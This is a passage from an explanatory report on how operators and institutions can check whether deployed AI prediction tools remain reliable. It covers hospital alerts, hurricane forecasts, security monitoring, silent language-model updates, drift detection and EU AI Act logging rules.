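The reverse can happen when staff withhold treatment from people with a poor forecast. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. A model predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and the hospital treats only the patients with slow-growing tumours, who are expected to live longest. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. The patients who would have benefited go without it and die sooner, as the model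 predicted. The survival gap between the two groups widens, so the model's AUROC stays good or improves while patients are worse off.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues then work out what a change in AUROC means in a simple setting. Staff used to treat everyone or no one, and now they treat only the patients on one side of a threshold, using a single yes-or-no feature:

| Patients treated with the model | Treated before | If AUROC rises | If AUROC falls |
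|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |
| High-risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Low-risk | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Low-risk | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy example is in the last row. The ward is closest to the top row, where a tool that helps patients looks less accurate after launch. Real wards differ from the table because nurses treated some patients before the tool arrived, so a hospital cannot use the table to determine whether its own tool is doing harm. The table does show that someone who watches only the AUROC cannot know whether a rise is good for patients. In simulations with treatment effects of ordinary size, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful models whose AUROC had risen by more than 0.1.

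They also prove that, in this setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after launch is useless for treatment decisions. If 29.6% of flagged patients deteriorated before nurses were shown the alerts, and 29.6% still deteriorate now that they are, the nurses' response has not lowered the rate.

In a silent trial, staff don't see the alerts, so their responses to them can't change the outcomes, but the trial ends when the tool goes live. After that, a hospital could withhold alerts for a random group of patients and compare outcomes. This would show how often the alerts are right when staff don't respond to them, and how much responding helps. It would also mean hiding warnings about some patients who are about to deteriorate, which staff may refuse to do once they believe the tool works.

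### Disagreement about the truth

Experts can disagree about a hurricane's position, as they can about sepsis or child neglect, because it is partly a matter of judgment. After a storm, the hurricane centre's analysts draw a "best track", which Cangialosi and colleagues describe as a subjectively smoothed history of the storm's path and strength. The track can differ by 5 to 10 miles from a position that forecasters knew accurately at the time, because the analysts deliberately remove brief wobbles.

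Small errors in recording outcomes can matter a great deal when the condition is rare. Suppose a reviewer on the first ward misjudges 2% of patients at random. Of the 950 who did not deteriorate, she records 19 as having deteriorated. The tool gave no alert for most of these 19, so it seems to have missed 27 patients instead of 10, and its apparent catch rate falls from 80% to 60%. If she can see the alerts while she decides, her errors are more likely to agree with the tool and make it look better than it is. A hospital can estimate the size of the problem by having two people review the same cases separately, without seeing the alerts.

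### How many outcomes are enough

Even perfect records leave uncertainty due to chance. For a share *p* of right alerts among *n* alerts, a common 95% interval (the Wilson interval) is:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²]) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), where *z* = 1.96

For the ward's 40 right alerts out of 135, this formula gives an interval of about 23% to 38%. A nurse who has seen 7 alerts in roughly a week, 2 of them right, has almost the same hit rate, but her interval runs from about 8% to 64%. If the threshold for acting is 10%, the ward's results support acting on alerts because the whole interval is above the threshold. The nurse's interval includes 10%, so she can't tell from her results whether the hit rate is high enough. Narrowing the interval to 5 points on either side would take about 320 alerts, which the ward collects in under two and a half months but a nurse who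 sees 27 a month collects in about a year. The formula also assumes that alerts are independent, so she would learn even less from seven alerts about the same patient.

A run without errors is easy to overrate. If the tool's error rate is *e*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* cases is (1 − *e*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *e* is about 3/*n*. This gives the "rule of three", which says that after *n* cases without an error, the error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. A nurse who has seen 100 cases without an alert and no misses can therefore rule out a miss rate above about 3% with 95% confidence, but can't rule out the true rate of 1.2%. At that rate, about 30% of such runs contain no misses.

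For very short runs, the exact limit is lower than 3/*n* but still high. One pilot whom Storath and colleagues interviewed had diverted four or five times in twelve years. If a tool had given him good advice on five diversions, its error rate could still be as high as 45%.

### Feedback in five fields

How quickly and completely operators learn the truth depends on their work. The entries below describe typical conditions, and individual organisations will differ.

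| Field | Delay | Completeness | Who decides the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather (hurricanes) | Hours for a first check, months for the final track | Nearly complete for a storm's position and strength, less so for its size | The forecasting agency's analysts |
| Radiology | Minutes to weeks if another test follows, years for some missed cancers | Good for findings that lead to a biopsy or operation, poor for scans reported as normal | Pathologists, doctors reading later scans, or a panel of radiologists |
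| Security monitoring | Hours to months, or never | Most investigated alerts get a verdict, but undetected attacks get none | Usually the analyst who handled the alert |
| Aviation diversions | Hours | Few cases, and only the chosen airport's result is visible | The crew and the airline, or accident investigators |
| Military targeting | Minutes to years, or never | Uneven after a strike, poor for targets that nobody attacked | Usually the attacking force, though outsiders may dispute its account |

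A crew that diverts and lands safely cannot tell from the landing whether the tool recommended the best airport, because they never find out what would have happened at the others. In targeting, a strike can destroy the evidence of who or what was there, and the force that assesses the result has an interest in finding that it was right.

### Hurricane forecasts

Hurricane forecasting avoids most of these problems. An evacuation does not move the storm, and forecasters keep tracking it whatever any model predicted. Each official forecast gives the storm's position and maximum wind at eight times, from 12 to 120 hours ahead. After the season, the centre measures the distance between each forecast position and the best track. It converts this error into skill by comparing it with a simple baseline, which uses past storms and the current storm's motion but no information about the state of the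 atmosphere:

skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

In 2025 the centre used AI models in live forecasting for the first time. One of them came from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. It produces 50 forecasts for each storm, and the centre scores their average. These are average track errors for 2025 in nautical miles, from Cangialosi and colleagues:

| | Atlantic, 24 h | 72 h | 120 h | Eastern Pacific, 24 h | 72 h | 120 h |
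|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official forecast | 31.1 | 81.4 | 168.5 | 27.3 | 52.6 | 111.9 |
| Google DeepMind | 26.4 | 66.5 | 173.1 | 27.5 | 45.3 | 87.3 |
| HCCA (weighted mix of models) | 31.3 | 87.4 | 162.4 | 26.3 | 57.3 | 121.3 |
| European physics-based model | 37.8 | 102.7 | 174.5 | 35.1 | 71.0 | 136.1 |
| US physics-based model (GFS) | 46.0 | 128.6 | 362.3 | 30.0 | 78.2 | 159.1 |
| Baseline | 88.8 | 293.5 | 428.8 | 71.6 | 230.9 | 403.7 |
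| Forecasts compared | 170 | 103 | 59 | 157 | 87 | 49 |

At 72 hours in the Atlantic, DeepMind's average track error was 18% smaller than the official forecast's, a skill of 77% against 72%. At 120 hours, its track error was slightly larger than the official forecast's in the Atlantic but 22% smaller in the eastern Pacific. For wind strength, it roughly matched the official forecast in the Atlantic and did worse in the Pacific, where its average error at 72 hours was 12.9 knots against 10.5. Forecasters therefore need to judge how far to trust the model separately for track and wind strength, for each ocean and for each lead time.

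The 59 five-day forecasts in the Atlantic came from at most 11 named storms, because the model was not available for the first two of the season. Forecasts made six hours apart for the same storm also tend to have similar errors. The difference between 173.1 and 168.5 miles is therefore weak evidence that the official forecast was better. The track average also includes a forecast only if the storm was still a tropical cyclone at the time being forecast, so it does not penalise a model for predicting that a storm will persist after it has in fact dissipated.

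Forecasters had to use the model during the 2025 season, before these results existed. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett explains that the centre and its partners tested AI tools before using them for operational decisions, and that forecasters adopted them gradually as they gained experience. Norcross recalls in *Thinking about El Niño, Hurricane Season 2026, and AI* that for most of the season, forecasters did not know how much weight to give DeepMind's forecasts.

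Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica in October. Google DeepMind's *AI breakthrough* (2026), the developer's own account, reports that five days ahead, the model gave 80% confidence in a landfall at Category 5, the highest level. Melissa was the first storm that the centre forecast would reach Category 5 while it was still in Category 1. One landfall is not enough to tell whether 80% was the right level of confidence. *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model* (Freedman, 2025) reports that Hogsett told CNN that performance over a whole season matters more than any one storm.

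The season's results changed the tools that forecasters use. The National Hurricane Center's *NHC Track and Intensity Models*, updated in June 2026, lists DeepMind's model among those the center averages to forecast track, strength and the size of the wind field. HCCA, which weights models by their past performance, did not yet include it. The same page still states that official forecasts have smaller errors on average than any individual model. This does not match the 2025 track results, though it may be true over several years. A forecaster who read only that sentence would trust DeepMind's track forecasts too little.

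When Hurricane Isaias formed in October 2026, the National Hurricane Center's forecasts closely followed those of DeepMind's model from the first advisory. In KSL's *Why the National Hurricane Center bet big on AI to forecast Isaias*, the centre's director, Michael Brennan, gives the model's record so far and the inconsistency of the physics-based models as reasons. KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026) reports that conventional models first pointed towards south-eastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's pointed to the western Florida Panhandle, where Isaias came ashore. Infobae's *El modelo de IA de Google acertó la ruta del huracán Isaias* (2026) reports that the official forecast was still 20% to 40% more accurate than DeepMind's on the storm's strength, and that the model had done poorly on the track of Hurricane Simon in the Pacific.

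Results for the 2026 season are preliminary, since the centre's report on 2025 did not appear until the end of March 2026. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) gives combined figures for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to 6 September, from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the centre. DeepMind's track errors were up to 30% smaller than the official forecast's at five days, while HCCA did best on strength. The large gain at five days is closer to the model's 2025 results in the Pacific than to those in the Atlantic, which may reflect where the storms were. WFTV's *NOAA report shows 2026 hurricane season shattered records* (2026) reports that the Atlantic had only one hurricane in 2026 while the Pacific broke records. The combined figures therefore provide little new evidence about Atlantic hurricanes.

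Average error also doesn't measure how steady a forecast is from one run to the next, which forecasters value. During Hurricane Lowell, DeepMind had the smallest track errors, but its forecast jumped around between runs, while the official forecast shifted gradually. According to Local 10, the centre accepts some loss of accuracy for this steadiness because officials find it easier to plan an evacuation around a forecast that does not keep changing.

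The people who check the model are not fully independent of its developer. Cangialosi, Martinez and Franklin co-authored *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) with DeepMind's researchers, and forecasters at the National Hurricane Center helped Google train the model on best tracks. This matters less than it would in many fields, because the forecasts are on record before the storm arrives and the centre publishes the errors of its individual official forecasts back to 1970. Unlike the first Epic sepsis model, the model also predicts the quantity on which the centre scores it, because it was trained on best tracks.

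The centre also uses its past errors to draw the cone on the public map issued with each forecast. The cone consists of circles large enough to contain two-thirds of the official forecast's errors over the previous five years. For 2026, the Atlantic circle for a 72-hour forecast has a radius of 95 nautical miles.

### Security alerts

A security analyst might get an alert that an employee's account has logged in from a new country. She reads the logs, perhaps calls the employee, and closes the alert or passes it on. Her verdict is usually recorded as the true outcome. But a competent intruder tries to look like the employee, so the attacks she wrongly dismisses are likely to be the ones that look most ordinary. If nobody reopens closed alerts, these attacks are recorded as false alarms by the tool, and the record understates the tool's reliability and overstates the analyst's.

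Missed attacks are harder to check than alerts, because the organisation learns of them only if someone discovers the damage. By then it may have deleted the logs that would show when the attack began. Locking an account as soon as an alert appears can also prevent the analyst from learning whether the person using it was a thief or an employee on holiday.

Whether an alert counts as correct also depends on the question the team is asking. An administrator who copies a large database at night may set off a rule for unusual copying. The alert correctly identified unusual copying, but there was no attack. One team may record the alert as correct and another as false, so the tool's hit rate will differ between them even if it behaves identically.

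Reviewing a random sample of closed alerts gives limited evidence about missed attacks. If a second analyst rechecks 100 of 1,000 closed alerts and finds no attacks, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 30 attacks among the 1,000. That bound is too high to reassure an organisation that a single intrusion could cripple. The team can also stage attacks and count how many the tool detects. It then knows the truth for every staged attack, as researchers do in a simulation, but the resulting detection rate applies only to the methods the team thought to try, and real attackers have a reason to choose others.

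### Override rates as a substitute

The override rate, or how often operators reject a tool's advice, is a poor substitute for checking whether the advice was right, because it also depends on the operator's threshold for acting. Its appeal is that software can calculate it without following up on cases. On the first ward, 70% of alerts are false, so a nurse with no other information should give each alert a 30% chance of being true. If her threshold is 10%, she should override none of them, and if it is 33.3%, she should override them all. The override rate would rise from 0% to 100% with no change in the tool.

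When a nurse examines each patient, her overrides are a better signal, but they still don't give the tool's hit rate. Suppose, as before, that her examination leaves her worried in 80% of true alerts and 20% of false ones, and that she overrides the alert whenever she is not worried. She then overrides 84 of 135 alerts, or 62%, which is close to the 70% that are false. But 8 of those overrides are wrong, and she follows 19 false alerts. On the second ward, 93% of alerts are false and the same nurse would override 76%. An alert there is about a quarter as likely to be right, but her override rate is only 14 points higher.

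The rate also excludes the 10 patients who had no alert, since there was nothing to override. Workload and approval rules, such as Allegheny County's, affect it too.

Overrides become informative when someone later checks both the advice operators followed and the advice they rejected against the actual outcome. Hurricane forecasters produce such evidence every six hours, because their centre scores both its official forecast and the models that the forecast departed from. At 72 hours in the Atlantic in 2025, the official track forecast had a larger average error than DeepMind's, so the differences reduced accuracy on average. In the eastern Pacific, the differences made forecasts of wind strength more accurate. Some of the differences were not deliberate, since some AI models did not reach forecasters reliably in time.

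Even without such follow-up, a change in the override rate is worth investigating. If nurses on one ward reject twice as many alerts after a software update, the tool may have become worse, or the update may have moved the button for rejecting alerts. Reviewing a random sample of rejected and accepted alerts from before and after the update would help show which happened.

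## How evidence is passed on and when it goes out of date

A nurse who joins the first ward in June did not see the alerts the tool raised in May. She knows about them only from what the software recorded and what her colleagues tell her, and both are incomplete. The older this evidence is, the more likely it is that the patients, the data, the ward's routines or the tool have changed since.

### What reaches the next operator

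One operator's experience can reach the next by seven common routes:

| Route | What it keeps | What it drops | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event log | Scores, inputs, times and clicks, for every case if the software stores them | Reasons, what the nurse saw at the bedside, often the outcome | Data staff and the vendor, seldom nurses |
| Shift handover | Patients who need attention now | Patients who did well, the tool's overall record | The incoming shift |
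| Word of mouth | Striking failures and rescues, tips on when to ignore the tool | Dates, software versions, the number of ordinary cases | Whoever is in the conversation |
| Incident report | A detailed account of one failure | Successes and most minor failures | Safety staff and managers, sometimes the vendor or a regulator |
| Monitoring dashboard | Counts and rates for a period | Individual cases and their context | Managers and data staff, and operators who have access |
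| Review meeting | A few chosen cases and the group's decision | Routine cases, and often the reasons for the decision | People who attend or get the minutes |
| Retraining | Patterns in past cases, as changes to the model | Reasons, and anything missing from the data | Nobody directly |

Most ways of passing on evidence leave out the uneventful successes, which make up most of the tool's record. Suppose the tool misses 10 patients a month on the first ward and wrongly flags 95, and staff file incident reports for 5 of each. After a year there are 120 reports, half of them about misses. A new nurse who reads them learns in detail how the tool fails, but not how often. She might also conclude that misses are as common as false alarms, when false alarms are more than nine times as common.

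A nurse who judges an alert has often finished her shift by the time anyone knows whether it was right. Suppose she tells the next shift that the tool flagged a patient who she thinks is fine. If he collapses four hours later, her colleague learns that the alert was right, but she may never hear. Many hospitals structure handovers using SBAR (situation, background, assessment and recommendation). These headings concern the patient, so a nurse who wants to pass on something about the tool has to add it herself.

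Advice that colleagues pass on by word of mouth, or agree in a review meeting, tends to stay in use after the reason for it has gone. Staff might agree at a meeting in March that nurses can ignore alerts for dialysis patients because the tool misreads their blood tests. If the vendor fixes the fault in May, the advice becomes wrong, but a nurse who hears it in June has no way to tell that it refers to an older version. Qualifications also get lost, as when the intelligence staff in Dorton and Stanley's collection passed an AI's rough estimate to their superiors as fact.

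Event logs are the most complete of these records, and they are mainly useful later, when someone needs to reconstruct what happened. De-Arteaga and colleagues could study the faulty scores in Allegheny County only because they could compare the scores that call screeners had seen with recalculated ones. The screeners did not have the recalculated scores while they were taking calls. Hurricane forecasters, unusually, can check how accurate their tools have been, because their centre publishes its own errors and those of its models.

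A dashboard can show the log to the people who use the tool, but it needs to cover the quality of the tool's output. *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing business AI systems, warns that monitoring only software errors and response times will miss a decline in that quality. In its example, a travel assistant sometimes stops following its instruction to list non-stop flights first. No error message appears, and the problem may run for weeks before anyone connects it with falling customer satisfaction.

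Retraining uses past experience without anyone having to read it, but it can also introduce errors. If nurses on the first ward act on the tool's alerts and prevent 30 of the 40 deteriorations it correctly predicted, the month's records show 20 patients who deteriorated instead of 50. A model retrained on those records will rate patients like those 30 as low-risk and may stop raising alerts for them.

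### A running score

Wilchek, Luther and Batarseh (2026), in *From Explainable AI to Human-Centered System Reliability*, propose condensing past evidence into a score that changes as new evidence arrives. Their software, PerceptiSync, is for groups such as search-and-rescue teams, whose members receive detections from AI systems and from one another. It counts a new piece of information as positive evidence about its source if something else corroborates it, as negative if something contradicts it, and as uncertain if it remains ambiguous. The basic score is:

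reliability = positive / (positive + negative + uncertain)

Users choose how cautiously the score changes and how many consecutive reliable observations are needed to raise it. They can also replace the score with their own judgment. A newcomer could quickly see from the score how a source has performed, which would take hours to work out from a log.

The formula treats uncertain evidence as negative, so alerts whose outcomes are not yet known would lower the ward tool's score. Corroborated evidence can also be wrong, since two systems that read the same faulty sensor will corroborate each other. And because the score depends on the user's settings, two people can see different scores for the same evidence, and someone who takes over a colleague's screen sees a score that reflects how cautious the colleague's settings are. In a simulated search-and-rescue exercise that Wilchek and colleagues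 describe, more cautious settings went with lower scores and slower decisions.

### How aviation does it

Aviation has worked on this problem for decades and uses two kinds of record together. One is voluntary reports of things that went wrong or nearly did. In the United States, pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send these to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976 for the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration. NASA's analysts can call the reporter for more detail before they remove identifying information and add reports to a public, searchable database. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty if it involved no crime or accident.

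Incident reports preserve the context of a problem and let people at other airlines read about it, but NASA warns against using the number of reports to estimate how common a problem is, because reporting is voluntary. To calculate rates, airlines analyse the data that aircraft record on ordinary flights, including uneventful ones. An airline can use these data to work out what share of its landings were too fast, but not what the crew was thinking.

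The ward could get the rates from its log and the reasons from its nurses, but someone would have to link each report to the matching log entry. Anyone reading about a surgical patient the tool missed could then see how many similar patients it had been right about. Nurses would also need some of the protection that pilots have, because a nurse who overrode an alert for a patient who later collapsed has a strong reason not to write it down.

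### Why old evidence stops applying

Even a perfect record describes only the conditions under which it was collected. FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025), on measuring medical AI in real use, lists changes in clinical practice, patient demographics, data inputs and health care infrastructure among the causes of drift. It adds that user behaviour, workflow and new clinical guidelines can also affect a system.

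A change in patients can make an unchanged tool's alerts less reliable, as moving the tool to the second ward did. If the hospital opens a new unit for its sickest patients and the share of first-ward patients who deteriorate falls from 5% to 3%, the share of alerts that are correct falls by about a third, from 29.6% to 19.8%.

Data feeds change when a hospital replaces a monitor, a laboratory changes its units or, as in the kidney ultrasound trial by Kwong and colleagues, someone saves images in another format. A change in medical practice can also alter what data mean, even when the data look the same. Suppose doctors ordered a certain blood test only when they were worried about a patient, and the ward tool learned that patients who get the test often deteriorate. If the hospital makes the test routine on admission, the tool will raise alerts for patients nobody is worried about.

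The model can also change. Unlike the other causes, this one is deliberate and is usually meant to improve the tool.

### Better tools that make teams worse

An update can make a tool more accurate and still leave its users worse off. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) tested this with a game in which online workers sorted objects into defective and not defective. An AI called Marvin recommended an answer for each object. Workers who accepted it earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. They could instead pay for a perfect answer, but then they earned nothing for that object. Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, so always accepting its answer earned nothing on average. Workers could make money only by learning where Marvin failed, for instance on objects that were both blue and square.

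Halfway through the 150 objects, an update raised the accuracy of the AI tool, Marvin, to 85%. For one group of workers, Marvin made the same kind of errors as before but less often. For a second group, it erred only on some of the kinds of objects it had got wrong before, such as small blue squares. For a third group, it began to fail on objects it had previously got right. These workers did worse than they would have with the old, less accurate Marvin, because they had to relearn when to trust it. Updates that introduced no new errors improved results.

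The payments help explain the size of the effect. A worker who knew exactly when to accept would have earned an average of 3.2 cents per object before the update and 3.4 cents after it. Accepting a single new error cost 16 cents, which cancelled the 0.2-cent gain on 80 objects. Workers also found out after every object whether they had been right. Relearning would take much longer on a ward, where a nurse sees about 27 alerts a month and it takes a week to find out whether each one was right.

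Bansal and colleagues measure how many new errors an update brings with a compatibility score:

compatibility = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version got right

In one study, researchers trained models on 200 examples and compared them with versions retrained on 5,000. For a logistic regression that predicts deaths in hospital, the AUROC rose from 0.68 to 0.77, but the compatibility score between the old and new versions was only 40%. For a neural network doing the same task, compatibility was 76%. Real updates rarely involve 25 times as much data, so these figures probably overstate the disruption a typical update causes.

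Developers can reduce new errors in an update by adding an extra penalty during training for mistakes on cases the old version got right. Bansal and colleagues found that a moderate penalty made updates more compatible with little loss of accuracy, but requiring high compatibility could reduce accuracy. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) extends the method by fitting updates to individual users, with results that varied widely between users. Individual versions would also make it harder for nurses who share a tool on a ward to compare experiences.

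A high compatibility score is not enough to show that an update is safe. Suppose an update to the ward tool cuts false alarms from 95 to 60 a month but misses 10 more patients, all of them recovering from surgery:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 40 | 30 |
| False alerts | 95 | 60 |
| Missed patients | 10 | 20 |
| Accuracy | 89.5% | 92.0% |
| Share of alerts that are right | 29.6% | 33.3% |
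| Net benefit at a 10% threshold | about 29 | about 23 |

The tool is still right about 885 of the 895 patients it was right about before, so its compatibility score is 98.9%. Its accuracy and the share of its alerts that are correct have improved. But it misses twice as many cases, its net benefit has fallen, and all the new errors affect surgical patients. Nurses who had learned that surgical patients without an alert were safe would be the least likely to look for these errors.

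### Silent changes in language models

A hospital that installs its own software decides when to update it. But many products that use language models send each request to a provider's servers, where the provider can change the model without the hospital doing anything.

In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) distinguishes two ways evidence about a model can go out of date. The provider may keep the model but change how it runs, for example with new safety filters or default settings, or it may put a different model behind the same name. To test whether evidence about a model still holds after a year, Facchini asked models from five providers to decide how much to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in name and university.

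Only one of the four models from September 2025, a dated version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, was still available under its original name a year later. It received identical instructions on both occasions. It gave founders from elite universities larger investments, by 0.47 standard deviations in 2025 and 0.37 in 2026. A preference for founders with French names, 0.30 standard deviations in 2025, had disappeared by 2026. A joint test of all nine effects found a change (p = 0.005), but no single effect passed the strictest test, so the evidence that the model's behavior changed is stronger than the evidence about which effects changed. A repeat after five weeks found no detectable difference.

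The study measures bias in a task without right answers, so it does not show that the model became less accurate. Still, what an operator learns about a model's behavior may be out of date a year later, even if the model's name is the same. Replacing a model can have larger effects. When DeepSeek's newer model invested, it gave elite founders only slightly more money than others, but it invested in them far more often. Anyone who checked only the size of the investments would have thought the old bias had mostly disappeared.

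Other evidence supports this, though much of it comes from single cases. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 under the same name twice, two months apart. By the second test, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. The provider can assign that name to updated versions, so users had no guarantee that the model behind it would stay the same.

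A dated model name implies that the model's behaviour will stay the same, but it may not guarantee this. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared a model with fixed weights in June and August. One component of its bias had halved while another was unchanged, so a single summary score could have missed the difference. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) repeated a test on a dated version of GPT-4o. An effect that had been strong in May was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The paper calls a silent update the only plausible explanation, which is too confident because a fault in the test could also produce eight results of exactly zero.

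Some drift is small compared with the differences between products. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) found that a chatbot's scores 25 days apart differed less than the scores of two chatbots on the same day. Announced upgrades can change a tool's judgments far more. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), two versions of Anthropic's Opus model reviewed the same 24 papers with an instruction to accept about 30% of submissions. Opus 4.6 accepted 92% and Opus 5.5 accepted 12%. An editor who had learned how to interpret the older version's verdicts would have had to learn again for the newer one.

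Providers give limited warning before they retire or change a model. Facchini read their documentation in October 2026 and found that OpenAI and Mistral state a notice period of six months for retiring a generally available model, but each gave three months' notice for a model in the study. Anthropic states a period of 60 days, and Google states no minimum for stable versions. No contract guaranteed that a model would stay the same. On 8 October 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. It announced this in its changelog, which a developer might see but an operator probably would not.

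### Detecting a change

The usual way to notice that a tool has become less reliable is to track its hit rate over time. A control chart plots the rate for each period and marks the range within which it should stay if only chance is at work. For a usual rate *p* and *n* alerts per period, the limits are:

*p* ± 3√[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*]

The ward gets 135 alerts a month, of which typically 29.6% are right, so the limits are about 18% and 41%. If the true rate didn't change, the monthly rate would still fall outside them by chance in about one month in 300. If the true rate fell to 15%, the next full month would have about an 85% chance of falling below the lower limit. If it fell to 25%, that chance would be only about 3% in any month.

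Checking more often does not necessarily help. A week brings only about 31 alerts, which puts the lower limit at 5%, and a tool whose alerts are right 15% of the time would fall below that limit in only about one week in 24. A rolling hit rate, such as the rate for the last 135 alerts, updates with every new result but can mix results from before and after a change. Half a month after the fall to 15%, half of the alerts counted would still be from before the fall, and the rolling rate would be about 22%.

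Neither method can show whether a prediction was right until the outcome is known. On the ward, an alert counts as wrong only after a week, so the chart for May is not complete until 7 June. With two-year forecasts like Allegheny County's, the wait can be longer than the time a model is available. In April 2025, OpenAI released the version of GPT-4.1 that Facchini tested, and it plans to shut that version down in January 2027, 21 months later.

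A falling hit rate may mean that the tool has become worse, that fewer patients are deteriorating, or that nurses have become better at preventing what the alerts predict.

Two other checks give results sooner. One is to monitor the tool's inputs and outputs. A rise in missing oxygen readings, or twice as many alerts as last week, is visible the same day. Monitoring can't show whether the tool is still right, and it misses any change that doesn't affect the totals. If the tool still raised 135 alerts a month but for the wrong patients, the count would look normal.

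The other check is to run a fixed set of past cases through the tool every week. Their outcomes are already known, so there is no wait for results. A change in the answers shows that the model or the software around it has changed, but not whether this month's patients differ from last year's. The check must also allow for chance with language models, because they can answer the same question differently each time. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites work on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in which the same version gave different answers to the same question in 2.8% and 7.0% of cases. At 7%, a set of 200 cases would produce about 14 changed answers without any update, and a limit set as on the control chart would trigger an investigation at 25 or more.

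### How fast a record should forget

If a tool changes, the record of its past performance misleads until new results outweigh the old ones. Suppose that each month the ward updates its record of how often alerts are right by giving 80% of the weight to the old figure and 20% to the month's new results. The tool's alerts have been right 30% of the time. An update leaves the number of alerts at 135 a month, but only 15% of them are now right. After *t* months, the record shows on average:

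15% + 15% × 0.8ᵗ

The estimate is 27% after one month and 22.7% after three. It takes more than three months to get halfway to the true figure.

A record that gives old results less weight catches up faster but is less precise when nothing has changed. The last column shows how far chance alone could move a steady 30% in either direction, with 95% confidence:

| Weight kept each month | Shown after 1 month | Shown after 3 months | Margin if nothing changes |
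|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 28.5% | 25.9% | 1.8 points |
| 80% | 27.0% | 22.7% | 2.6 points |
| 50% | 22.5% | 16.9% | 4.5 points |
| None | 15.0% | 15.0% | 7.7 points |

The margins depend on how much evidence the record contains. If past results keep a share *w* of their weight each month, the record is about as precise as (1 + *w*)/(1 − *w*) months of equally weighted results. When *w* is 80%, this is nine months, or 1,215 alerts.

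If the ward knows when the update happened, it can start a new record on that day. After a month, once the last outcomes are known, the new record shows about 15%, with a 95% interval of about 10% to 22%. The new estimate is centred on the right figure but is much less precise than the old one appeared to be.

Which record is more useful depends on the decision. With a 10% threshold, nurses should act on the alerts both before and after the update, so the outdated figure does no harm. With a 20% threshold, they should stop acting on an alert alone after the update. The record that keeps 80% of its weight takes five months to fall below 20%, while the new record shows 15% after one month, and after two months its whole interval is just below 20%.

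If the update turns out to have changed nothing, restarting the record discards good evidence, and the ward's margin of error grows from 2.6 to 7.7 points. A compromise is to keep a little of the old record. If the ward counts it as 30 alerts, 9 of them right, the combined figure a month after the fall to 15% is 29 out of 165, or 17.6%. The pilot in Dorton and Stanley's report who wanted to reset trust after every update was in effect choosing a full restart, which makes sense when errors have serious consequences and updates are large. Operators can use either approach only if they know about the update.

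### What the rules require

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The log must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The Article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, and these include the names of the people who verified each result. For other systems, it does not specify that the log must contain the operator's decision or the outcome, and nobody can calculate a hit rate without them. This summary uses the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which includes the July 2026 changes.

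Under Articles 19 and 26, providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other laws provide otherwise. Six months is ample for the ward, but a hospital or agency using a tool that predicts two years ahead would delete the scores before it could check them if it kept logs only for the minimum period.

Article 26 also requires deployers to monitor the system as its instructions describe and, where relevant, to inform the provider. They must suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and report serious incidents immediately. The hospital sends this information to the provider and the authorities. The closest provision for nurses is Article 14, which requires that people overseeing a system be able to understand its capacities and limitations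 and notice when it behaves unexpectedly. The hospital decides how the day shift passes on what it noticed to the night shift.

Article 72 requires providers themselves to actively and systematically collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, according to SpringLex's *Article 72 Post-market monitoring by providers and post-market monitoring plan* (2024). The 2026 amendment keeps this duty and the written monitoring plan. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, the European Commission no longer has to adopt a binding template for the plan and will instead issue guidance by 2 September 2027.

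The high-risk requirements on logs and instructions do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, but Article 72 may already apply to some systems. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date for AI in certain products that EU safety law already regulates. If that date is right, providers of these systems must monitor compliance with requirements that do not yet apply.

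The Act also requires instructions for use to describe any changes to the system and its performance that the provider planned at the time of the original assessment. An unplanned change counts as a substantial modification if it affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. For systems that continue to learn in use, Article 15 requires developers to deal with feedback loops in which biased outputs influence later inputs. The ward model that learned from patients its alerts had saved is an example of a closely related problem.

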